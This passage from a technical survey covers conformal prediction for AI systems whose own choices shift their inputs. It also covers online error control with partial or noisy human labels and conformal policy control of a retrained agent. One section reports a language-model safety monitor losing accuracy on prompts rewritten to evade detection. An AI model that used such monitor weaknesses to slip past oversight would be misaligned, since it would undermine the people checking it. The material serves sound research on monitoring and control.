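This is the definition of conditional probability. Given the unordered collection of cases, the new score is a random draw from the scores with these shares as probabilities, so it lies at or below their weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Averaging over all possible collections gives the marginal guarantee. Replacing the unknown score with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

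Nobody knows all of f, but under multistep feedback covariate shift it factors into two products. The first contains the probability of each input given everything before it, and the second contains the probability of each answer given its input. The second product is the same for every ordering of the data, so it cancels. This leaves only the system's own selection probabilities, which the developer may know.

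A small example shows why the latest choice alone gives the wrong shares. Suppose a system has handled inputs a, b and c from a large library. It drew the first uniformly at random and chose the next two, retraining in between. With one earlier case, the rule picks c with probability 0.5 and a and b with probability 0.1 each. With two earlier cases, it picks c with probability 0.6 and a and b with probability 0.2 each. Using only the last choice gives c a share of 0.6 and a and b shares of 0.2 each.

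But a rule that favours c would probably have picked it earlier. For c to come last, the order must be a, b, c or b, a, c, which gives (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12. For a to come last, the order must be b, c, a or c, b, a, which gives (0.5 + 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.12. The result for b is also 0.12, so the correct share of each is one third.

Summing over every possible order of the data is impractical. With 32 initial cases and ten selected ones, there are 42!, or about 10⁵¹, orders. The initial cases are interchangeable, so if the model ignores the order of its training data, the number of terms falls to 33 × 34 × … × 42, or about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is still far too many. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the selection probabilities of the last d steps. At d = 3, the ten-step calculation has 40 × 41 × 42 = 68,880 terms.

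Computing time rises quickly with depth. In the reported timings, which started from 16 calibration cases, a depth of 3 took 1.6 milliseconds, a depth of 5 took 0.66 seconds and a depth of 6 took 14 seconds. If each further level also multiplied the time by about 22, a depth of 10 would take more than a month.

The assumption that training order doesn't matter is unrealistic for a language model fine-tuned in stages. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Barber and Tibshirani (2025) with extending the framework to order-sensitive algorithms.

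### Does the approximation hold up?

The theorem covers only the exact shares, so whether a depth of 2 or 3 is enough has to be tested. Prinster and colleagues first tested this on the fluorescent proteins, using 32 initial variants, λ = 8 and five rounds of design, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They compared full conformal prediction at depth 2 with the unweighted method and the one-step method. Depth 2 kept average coverage above the 90% target in all five rounds, for both red and blue fluorescence. The one-step method was adequate in the first round, as expected, but fell below the target in rounds two to four.

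They then ran ten rounds with a small neural network, using 32 training cases, 32 calibration cases and λ = 5, and repeated the experiment 500 times. Depths 3 and 4 kept coverage at the target throughout and gave almost the same results, while the unweighted and one-step methods again lost coverage. Starting with more data tended to make those two baselines worse. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a better-trained model proposes more extreme sequences, which would mean that a more capable system needs the correction more.

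The longer active-learning experiments used four datasets, covering airfoil noise, crime rates, medical spending and blog comments. Each experiment started with 64 training and 16 calibration cases, then added 70 labels one at a time, favouring inputs where the model's uncertainty was highest. A coin toss assigned each new label to training or calibration. Over 350 repetitions, depth 3 maintained the 90% coverage target on all four datasets. The unweighted method, the one-step method and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each hit or miss, all lost coverage.

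These experiments are good evidence that shallow approximations work over some tens of rounds. They don't show that the assumptions hold in practice, because Prinster and colleagues designed the experiments to satisfy them, writing the selection rules themselves and taking the answers from fixed datasets with simulated noise. An AI agent may also take thousands of steps, and nobody has shown that a depth of 3 is enough for that many.

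Some intervals in these experiments were infinite, which happens when the new case's share exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prevented this by capping the unnormalised selection probabilities before each selection, at the highest level that kept the new case's one-step share below α. In the active-learning experiments, the cap removed every infinite interval without losing coverage. Prediction error sometimes fell more slowly at first but ended at a similar level on most datasets. The cap loosened automatically as labels accumulated. Developers can similarly use likelihood ratios to decide whether a whole new policy is safe enough to deploy.

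### Where the assumptions fail

The method needs the selection probabilities, and a log of the system's choices is not enough to determine them. The formula uses the probability that the system would have picked each calibration input as its latest choice, so the developer must be able to compute this probability even for inputs the system didn't pick. In the multistep case, the developer must also compute what the probabilities would have been if the system had been trained on different data. Protein designers can often do this because they sample from a distribution they specified. When a design procedure improves a sequence through many small random changes, they can run it repeatedly and estimate the distribution from the results.

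Reweighting is much harder for a coding assistant, because its next input depends partly on its own earlier edits and partly on what users decide to ask, and no one has a formula for the users' part. A different problem arises when selection involves no randomness. If a system always takes the top-ranked input, almost every calibration case has a selection probability of zero, so nearly all the weight goes to the new case and the prediction set is unbounded. A developer who wants to reuse old labels therefore has to build some randomness into the selection.

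Overlap means that the calibration data could have contained any input the system may now choose. Suppose 99 calibration cases have weights that average 1, and α = 0.1. The set for a new case is unbounded if its weight exceeds 11, since 11/(99 + 11) = 0.1. So if the system now chooses a certain kind of bug report more than 11 times as often as before, the sets for those reports are unbounded and therefore useless. This failure is visible, so software can pass every case with an unbounded set to a person. If there are too many such cases, the saving in human checks disappears.

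A change in the relation between input and answer is more dangerous because the prediction sets don't reveal it. Fannjiang and colleagues can rely on a stable relation because nature determines how bright a given protein is. If a lender's interest rates push borrowers into default, the relation changes, and reweighting old inputs can't correct for that. The relation can also shift when X omits relevant information. If an agent picks tasks using a user's remarks, and the developer's X leaves those remarks out, tasks with the same X may be harder than before. X therefore has to include everything that affects both the selection and the answer.

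These weights correct for which inputs arrive. Correcting for which of those inputs a person labels requires a second set of weights, based on each input's probability of being reviewed.

### How many labels the weights use up

A developer who has drawn one calibration set wants a guarantee for that particular set, and reweighting makes this harder to provide. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) quantifies how much harder. In one example, a rare group makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution but 1% of the new cases, with everything else unchanged. The group's likelihood ratio is about 21. Earlier worst-case reasoning divides the size of the calibration set by the largest ratio, so 10,000 labels would count as about 480.

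That is too pessimistic, since 99% of the new cases are barely affected. Pournaderi proves that the main term depends on the average ratio over the fraction α of new cases where the ratio is largest. With α = 0.05 this average is 5.2, and the 10,000 labels are worth about 1,900. The guarantee is still an average over all new cases, so coverage can be very poor for the rare group, which contributes about five of those 10,000 cases.

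However a developer sets the threshold, coverage will differ from the target for some score distributions, by an amount that grows with the mean squared ratio. Even a mild shift can require many calibration cases. With a largest ratio of 4, a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, the simplest of Pournaderi's bounds requires at least 9,600 calibration cases to give a useful set, and a sharper one requires 1,100. Clipping, which means capping the largest weights, can reduce the requirement but introduces a bias, which the developer can calculate before labelling anything.

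### Estimating the weights

When the selection probabilities are unknown, a developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, which need no human checking. This is usually done by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability of 0.8 of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, up to a constant. In the airfoil experiment, two such classifiers both gave 91.0% coverage. One of them, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

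Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès that errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most half the weights' mean absolute error, so an average error of 0.1 lowers coverage by at most five percentage points. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that when there is no shift, using estimated weights gives up a guarantee that the unweighted method would have had. On the airfoil data without any shift, however, weights estimated by the random forest made coverage only slightly more variable.

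The airfoil data have five features, whereas an image or a bug report has thousands. A developer who knows what changed can sometimes avoid estimating weights from all of them. If a system selects bug reports only by product line, and the distribution of reports within each line stays the same, the ratio of product-line frequencies is the full likelihood ratio. Without such knowledge, a developer who uses a classifier to estimate the weights tends to get extreme values where calibration cases are scarce.

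Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio at all. They replace the single threshold with a function q(x) and show that coverage comes out right if q can be pulled towards the ratio r(x), up to a scale factor. The squared distance between q and r, averaged over the calibration inputs, has three parts:

- the average of q², which doesn't involve r;
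- minus twice the average of r × q, which equals minus twice the plain average of q over the new inputs;
- the average of r², which doesn't depend on q and can be dropped.

The method can therefore reduce the distance to r without computing r. Its coverage provably meets the target up to a small error term, and it did better than existing methods on crime data from US communities and on cell images from the WILDS benchmark.

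In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) choose weights directly, each below a fixed cap, so that the weighted calibration inputs match the new inputs on a large family of averages. On benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, this reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. Their bound on the error has one term for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The second term has such a large constant that, at 95% confidence, it falls below five percentage points only when the effective sample size exceeds 15,000. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why the method works than for certifying a particular deployment.

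A second version also drops new inputs that have no similar calibration cases. This makes the remaining weights more even, but the guarantee covers only the inputs that were kept, and someone has to handle the rest.

Another option is to account for uncertainty in the weights. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extends the permutation shares from prediction sets to whole predicted distributions. It gives each weight a range and computes a band covering every distribution that weights within those ranges could produce. If the ranges contain the true weights with 95% probability, the band contains a calibrated distribution with at least that probability. In tests that included protein design, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data.

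The same idea shows that a small calibration set can tolerate little error in the weights. In the four-score example, the threshold at a coverage of 0.6 was 4, because the calibration cases held 4/6 of the total weight. If every weight could be off by 10%, their share in the worst case is 3.6/(3.6 + 2.2) = 0.62, which is still above 0.6, so the threshold stays at 4. With errors of up to 20%, the share could fall to 3.2/(3.2 + 2.4) = 0.57, and the prediction set becomes unbounded.

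## Long-run error control when the change in the data is unknown

Likelihood-ratio weights correct for a shift that the developer can calculate or estimate. Often nobody can do either, for instance when users decide what to ask an assistant next. Other methods do not model the change. They check whether each prediction set contains the true answer, then make later sets larger if it does not and smaller if it does.

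### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target error rate α fixed but set the threshold with a working level αₜ, which moves after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set for case t missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. The threshold is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower level αₜ gives larger sets. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size used in the experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss and nine hits cancel out.

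The bound on the average error takes three steps.

1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of errors) at t = T.
3. Rearranging, the average error minus α equals (α₁ − final level)/(γT). This gap is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT) in either direction.

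The argument uses only arithmetic on a record of hits and misses, so the bound does not depend on where the cases came from. It holds under drift, under feedback, and even if an opponent picks each case after studying the earlier sets, as long as every case gets a correct label.

The bound on the gap between the error rate and the target can shrink slowly. With a starting level of 0.1, the bound after T cases is 0.905/(0.005T), or about 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. Most of the gap it allows is harmless, because the system would be making fewer errors than the target. Counting from the first case, the error rate can exceed the target by at most 0.105/(0.005T), or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases. The bound is much weaker for a user who starts counting later, when the level may have drifted anywhere between 0 and 1. Over a later run of L cases, the excess can reach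 about 202/L, or 20 percentage points for 1,000 cases.

A larger step size tightens all these figures but makes the sets erratic. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below 0, so the next set contains every possible outcome.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12. Its coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

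### What a long-run average permits

Suppose an assistant first handles 1,800 easy cases, all with scores below every calibration score. Each one is a hit, and the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. The next cases are hard, with scores above every calibration score, and 223 sets in a row miss before the level drops below 0. The error rate over all 2,023 cases is 11%, close to the target, but anyone who relied on the system during those 223 cases got a wrong set every time. An assistant could cause this itself if its success on easy tasks led users to give it harder ones.

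A rule can also meet the long-run rate without using any information about the data. If it outputs the set of all possible answers nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats, its error rate is exactly 10% in each block of ten. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) makes the general objection that convergence of the average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time, or useful sets.

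A good model can have a milder version of the problem because the bound is two-sided. If a classifier's top answer is right 99% of the time, it can reach a 10% error rate only by outputting empty sets in about 9% of cases. A user who only wants a ceiling on errors can avoid this by capping the level and keeping the top answer in every set.

### Guarantees over shorter stretches

Strongly adaptive methods are designed to perform well over time periods of any length. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) brought the idea to conformal prediction, and *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes a software package, sets out the steps. With each new case, the method starts another copy of the threshold-updating rule, which runs for a limited time. The threshold is a weighted average over the active copies, and a copy gains weight when its own threshold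 would have had a lower loss than the averaged one. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times the gap between the threshold and the true score when the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the gap when it is too high. Newer copies take larger steps, so they adjust sooner after a sudden change.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, describe the result as a coverage guarantee for windows of any length. Liang and colleagues are more sceptical of this line of work because such methods bound regret, the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight, and low regret often doesn't give each set the right chance of coverage.

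Liang and colleagues' own measure adds up, over all cases, the distance between 90% and the probability of coverage given the past. The rule that alternates between full and empty sets does badly on this measure. In every ten cases, the distance is 0.1 for each of the nine full sets and 0.9 for the empty one, so the total grows by 1.8. Liang and colleagues propose a method that renews its calibration data when it detects drift, and they prove that its total is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The proof requires independent cases, so it doesn't cover a system that influences its next inputs.

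Other variants give up part of the long-run bound. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) also uses the size of each miss, and dampens the update with a quantile of recent scores. On three synthetic and five real datasets, its intervals were usually narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage near the target. But its bound on the error rate contains a constant that does not shrink as the method runs longer.

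### When people check only some of the answers

All these updates depend on whether each past set contained the true answer. For stock volatility, that answer is available from market data the next day. For bug reports, a person may have to supply the label, and a method that requires a label for every case doesn't reduce human checking.

If labels arrive at random with a known probability p, a simple correction accounts for the missing ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) updates the score threshold directly, dividing the step by p when a label arrives and leaving the threshold unchanged when it doesn't. The average step is then p × (γ/p)(errₜ − α) = γ(errₜ − α), the same as if every label arrived.

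For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is (1 + γ/p)/(γT). With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 cases, this is 0.0201 if people label every case and 0.0210 if they label a tenth of them. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the actual error rate, but it can hold only on average over the random choice of labels, because a run might by chance receive none. At an error rate near 10%, the random choice of 1,000 labels adds a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points in a single run. The steps are also ten times larger than when every case is labeled. In tests on Amazon's stock price with 10% of labels, a high learning rate produced very wide intervals, while lower rates kept coverage near 90% with tight intervals.

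Zhao and colleagues then let a robot arm ask a human expert for help when its intervals grew wide. When the expert switched from wiping in a straight line to a zigzag, the robot asked more often than one using an older method, and learned the new movement faster. The correction can fail in this kind of use, because it allows the chance of a label to depend on the input but not on whether the answer is wrong. Random audits meet that condition, but it is broken when a person steps in because the robot is visibly failing.

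*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge about likely scores to the same correction. The paper tests the method on locating devices by radio signal in three buildings, with labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of cases. The building with the most training data got the fewest labels. Over 2,400 cases, the error rate converged to the 10% target, while a Bayesian method without a coverage guarantee ended above it. The target applies to the three buildings together, so the error rate could still be higher in the building that people check least.

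If nobody knows how cases were selected for labelling, no update rule can help, because the observed data can't determine coverage on the unlabelled cases. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove this in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*. The earlier example, in which errors tripled among the automated cases while the reviewed error rate stayed flat, is one case of this. Their long-run guarantee assumes that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a label arrives is unrelated to the data.

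Tu and Giesecke also borrow labels from similar series. To forecast a Tokyo stock, for example, their method calibrates on US stocks whose trading day has already ended, giving more weight to those with a similar history. On four real datasets, it had the highest coverage for the worst-covered targets, and the borrowed labels helped most when the target had few labels of its own. But there is no way to check from the data that the other series are similar enough. They construct two situations with identical observations, and the method never misses in one but misses half the time in the other.

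### When the label appears only if the set contains it

In document search, a user can point out the right document only if the system has shown it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, designed a method for this kind of partial feedback, but its guarantee holds only when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Yang and colleagues drop that assumption and allow an opponent who reacts to the system's earlier choices.

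The method picks among a fixed list of K thresholds. After a hit, the true answer is known, so the method can compute how every threshold would have done. After a miss, it is known only that all stricter thresholds would have missed too, and the method has to estimate how the looser ones would have done. With high probability, the excess over the target error rate shrinks roughly as √(K ln K / T), plus a remainder studied partly by experiment.

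On ImageNet images, with 200 thresholds, 50,000 cases and a 15% target, the error rate approached the target even when the scoring rule changed over time. The method of Ge and colleagues had trouble adapting, and its error rate kept deviating from the target. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results, since with the same settings the main term of the bound allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 36 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis is possible.

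With this kind of feedback, someone still has to check every set and report whether it contains the right answer. Each check is easier, though, because choosing from a shortlist takes less work than finding the answer from scratch.

### When the system either answers or asks

A system that escalates some cases and handles the rest alone may never learn whether its answers were correct. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. In each round, the system either outputs a prediction set or asks for the label, but not both.

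The system asks for the true answer at random, with probability ε = T^(−1/3), and keeps a running total for each threshold in a list. A threshold's reward R is zero if its set would have missed the truth. Otherwise it lies between a chosen value β and 1, and is higher for stricter thresholds. When the system doesn't ask, it adds 1 to every total. When it asks, it adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to each threshold's total. If ε is 5%, a threshold that would have missed the truth gets −19 when the system asks and 1 when it doesn't. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the threshold's true reward. The totals are therefore right on average, and the system chooses thresholds with high totals more often.

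With M thresholds and T cases, expected coverage is at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), even if rounds spent asking people for labels count as misses. For 32 thresholds and 8,584 cases, the subtracted term is 0.23, so β = 0.9 guarantees only 67% expected coverage. Reducing that term to 0.05 requires about 840,000 cases, of which people would label about 8,900, or 1%.

Skalse and colleagues tried this on safety monitoring for language models. A small classifier sorted prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. It was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. On the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72% (counting rounds spent requesting a label as misses), and the average set held three of the 14 categories. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller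 sets at the same coverage, but the difference was modest given that the new method requested only about 5% of labels. About 24% of the sets the system output omitted the right category, so the monitor is still a weak safeguard.

The guarantee also assumes that the stream of cases is fixed in advance. An adversary may choose the cases, but they can't depend on the system's actions. A user who rephrases a request after a refusal violates this assumption, so the method lacks the protection against feedback that adaptive conformal inference has.

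### When the reports are wrong

Human checks contain mistakes, and the update treats false reports the same as true ones. Suppose the true error rate is e and each report of a hit or miss is wrong with probability p. The update then pushes the reported error rate, e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p, towards 10%, instead of e itself. At p = 5%, the true rate settles at 5.6%. At p = 10%, the true rate has to be zero, which generally requires sets that contain every possible answer. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, found this pattern on a task with 100 image classes, where coverage rose close to 100% and the sets grew towards the full list of classes.

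A tired reviewer causes the opposite problem by missing errors without marking correct answers as wrong. If reviewers miss 15% of errors, a reported error rate of 10% means a true rate of 11.8%. If they miss half, the true rate is 20%. The long-run guarantee then covers only the reported error rate, not the true error rate of the answers.

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. The first ignores reports that can't be true, such as a miss for a set that contains every possible answer, which reduced the excess coverage but didn't remove it. The second estimates the rate of false reports by using sets whose outcome is certain. In the image experiment, the first 45 sets contained every class and the next five were empty, so any reported miss among the 45 and any reported hit among the five had to be false. With this correction, coverage stayed close to 90% over 10,000 images. When false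 reports came in long spells, the correction worked only if sets with certain outcomes were used often enough to track those spells.

These probes resemble the planted errors used to check whether reviewers are attentive. The version with 50 initial probes assumes that false alarms and overlooked errors are equally likely, which is doubtful for human reviewers, and only five of those 50 can reveal an overlooked error. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects the update with a modified loss and proves that the gap then shrinks as 1/√T, but only for uniformly random label errors whose rate the developer already knows.

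### Fixed weights and a bounded loss of coverage

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* takes a different approach to unknown change. The developer gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data and usually higher for recent cases. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Z is the sequence of cases including the new one, and Zⁱ is that sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation between the distributions of case i and the new case.

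Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case. If the latest case has weight 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. With equal weights on 10,000 cases, the same bound is 100 points. The decaying weights put most of the total on the latest hundred labels, so people have to keep supplying new ones. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

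This bound applies to the next case, whereas adaptive conformal inference controls only an average over many cases. But the developer has to assume a limit on how fast the data change. Feedback makes that assumption harder to defend, because the factor of two requires independent cases. If a system reacts to each case, swapping an old case with the new one may produce a sequence that the system could not have generated. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound is useless unless such cases have very little weight.

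## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

The methods described so far take a system's behaviour as given and adjust the prediction sets around it. A developer who has just retrained an agent must also decide whether to let the new version act, and how freely. A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, that a system uses to choose an action in a given context. Only the old policy has a record of actions that people have checked.

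Likelihood ratios let the developer estimate the new policy's risk from the safe policy's record. Suppose an agent has three actions, and only the third is harmful, with a loss of 1. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy takes the harmful action six times as often, so each harmful case counts six times. On average this gives the right answer, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. But a record of ten cases has a 35% chance of containing no harmful action, and then the estimated risk is zero.

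### Picking the boldest policy that looks safe

Developers usually have many candidate policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the risk of each one and deploying the boldest whose estimate is under the tolerance favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. The same bias, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, arises when a developer picks the best of twenty versions on one set of test cases.

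Suppose the tolerance is 10%, every candidate has a true risk of 15%, and a candidate passes if it makes at most nine errors on 100 cases. A single candidate has a 5.5% chance of passing. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 68% with 20 candidates and 99.7% with 100.

Testing the chosen policy on fresh cases would remove the bias, but it would require running a policy that may be unsafe. Prinster and colleagues instead account for the selection in the calibration, building on an older method for choosing a single setting.

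### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with one control parameter, λ, where a higher λ makes the system more cautious. In their polyp-detection example, raising λ marks more pixels of an image as possible polyp, and the loss is the share of true polyp pixels that the system misses. If losses lie between 0 and B, the method picks the smallest λ for which

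(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, and B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the formula allows nine misses, as before.

The proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that the new case's loss is known too, and let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
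2. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is at most α.
3. The real method uses B instead of the new loss. This can only make it more cautious, so the λ it picks is at least λ*.
4. If no loss ever rises as λ rises, the expected loss at the chosen λ is no higher than at λ*, and therefore at most α.

On polyp images, with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average risk over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987.

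Step 4 fails for many useful losses. Suppose software deletes claims from a chatbot's answer in which the model's confidence is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. An answer with three true claims and one false one has a loss of 0.25. If a higher threshold deletes two of the true claims, the loss rises to 0.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise with the threshold, the method's risk can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the tolerance.

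They also restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This makes the method very conservative if the losses rise and fall a lot.

### Losses that can rise as well as fall

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) keeps the original rule and calculates how far the risk can exceed the tolerance. With m settings to choose from and n independent calibration cases, the excess is at most of order √(log m / n), provided the most cautious setting is safe on average. For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. Doubling the number of settings raises the bound for 1,000 cases only to 0.061.

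A developer can subtract this amount from the tolerance in advance. With 1,000 cases, a tolerance of 0.1 becomes a target of 0.044, which the most cautious setting must then meet. Aldirawi and colleagues also construct cases in which the rule exceeds the tolerance by an amount of this order, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bases a guarantee on stability, meaning how little the result depends on any single case. The analysis compares the real method with a reference rule that chooses the setting using all n + 1 cases. Each case is left out in turn and scored at the setting chosen from the others. If the average loss is then at most s higher than under the reference rule, and the reference rule keeps the risk below α − s, the real method keeps the risk below α. For losses that never rise as the setting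 increases, s = 0, which recovers the original guarantee. For arbitrary bounded losses on a grid of settings, s shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For smooth losses whose average crosses α steeply and only once, s shrinks as 1/n.

Angelopoulos estimated s by resampling the calibration data. The estimate was 0.006 for an image classifier that abstains when unsure (1,000 cases) and 0.00007 for the share of wrongly marked pixels in polyp images (500 cases). Both are far below the worst case of Aldirawi and colleagues, whose simplest counterexample uses settings with independent errors. But neighbouring confidence thresholds treat most cases identically, so their errors are closely related. The correction may be small in practice, but nobody has proved that the resampling estimate is reliable.

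Prinster and colleagues reverse the search, starting at the most cautious setting and moving towards bolder ones, stopping before the first that fails. The original rule could accept a bold setting even if more cautious ones had failed. The new guarantee is α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves on average when one calibration case replaces another. Without such conditions, reversing the search isn't enough, and they give a three-case example in which the risk is 1.5 times the tolerance. Their method picks settings at least as cautious as those from Angelopoulos's method and needs a generally weaker form of stability, but neither result is a special case of the other.

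They tested this version on nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The software deleted claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits and 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss stayed at or below the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the repair by Angelopoulos and colleagues and as Learn then Test, which uses statistical tests to find safe thresholds. It often kept many more.

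The result is good evidence that the method works in practice, but it provides little evidence about the theorem. The loss for an answer jumps whenever the threshold passes the score of one of its claims, so no useful K exists. The labels also came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the experiment controlled errors as labeled by that model.

### Conformal policy control

Many losses don't depend on any adjustable setting. For example, no threshold changes whether a cell can produce a given protein design. Prinster and colleagues therefore use the control parameter to adjust the policy rather than the loss.

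Developers already keep new policies close to old ones, often by penalising the distance between them during training. But a penalty weight has no direct meaning in terms of risk. To find one that keeps failures below 5%, a developer has to try several, and each trial means running a policy of unknown risk. Conformal policy control takes the tolerance α as its input and works out the allowed distance from the safe policy's data:

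1. **Clip.** For each action, take the smaller of two numbers: the new policy's probability, and β times the safe policy's probability.
2. **Renormalise.** Divide the results by their total so that they sum to 1.
3. **Estimate the risk.** Weight each calibration case by how much more probable its action is under the clipped policy than under the policies that produced the data. Add an imaginary case with the worst loss, B, and the largest weight that any new case could have. The estimate is the weighted average loss.
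4. **Raise β.** Start with β so small that the result is the safe policy, then increase it. Stop when the estimate exceeds α and keep the last value that passed.
5. **Sample.** Draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability β × safe probability / new probability, or always if that number is above 1. After a rejection, draw again.

In the three-action example, the first two steps give the following policies.

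| β | Clipped values | Total | Resulting policy | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60 |

At β = 1 the harmful action is still twice as likely as under the safe policy, because renormalising divides every value by 0.5. At β = 6 nothing is clipped.

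To sample at β = 1, the system accepts every draw of the first two actions and one in six draws of the third. It accepts half of all draws, so each action takes two draws on average. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of those actions takes fewer draws. Either way, sampling doesn't require computing the total over all possible actions, which would be impossible for a language model that can write any text. The developer can also change the tolerance without retraining either policy.

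The risk doesn't always rise with β. If the second action were the harmful one, the safe policy would have a risk of 0.4 and the new policy 0.3, but the clipped policy at β = 0.75 would have a risk of 0.63. Clipping favours actions that both policies choose fairly often, which here means the second action. Because a blend of two acceptable policies can be riskier than either, every smaller β must pass too. With a tolerance of 0.45, this requirement would stop the search before it reached the unclipped policy, even though that policy is safer than the one the search started from.

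### What finite data add

The table uses the true probabilities and assumes that the developer knows which action is harmful. With α = 0.2, it would allow β = 1. In practice the developer has only a record, say 100 checked cases from the safe policy, with the three actions appearing 50, 40 and 10 times. At β = 1, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, and over the 100 cases they add up to 100. The imaginary case has a weight of 2 and a loss of 1, so the estimated risk is

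(10 × 2 + 2) / (100 + 2) = 0.216.

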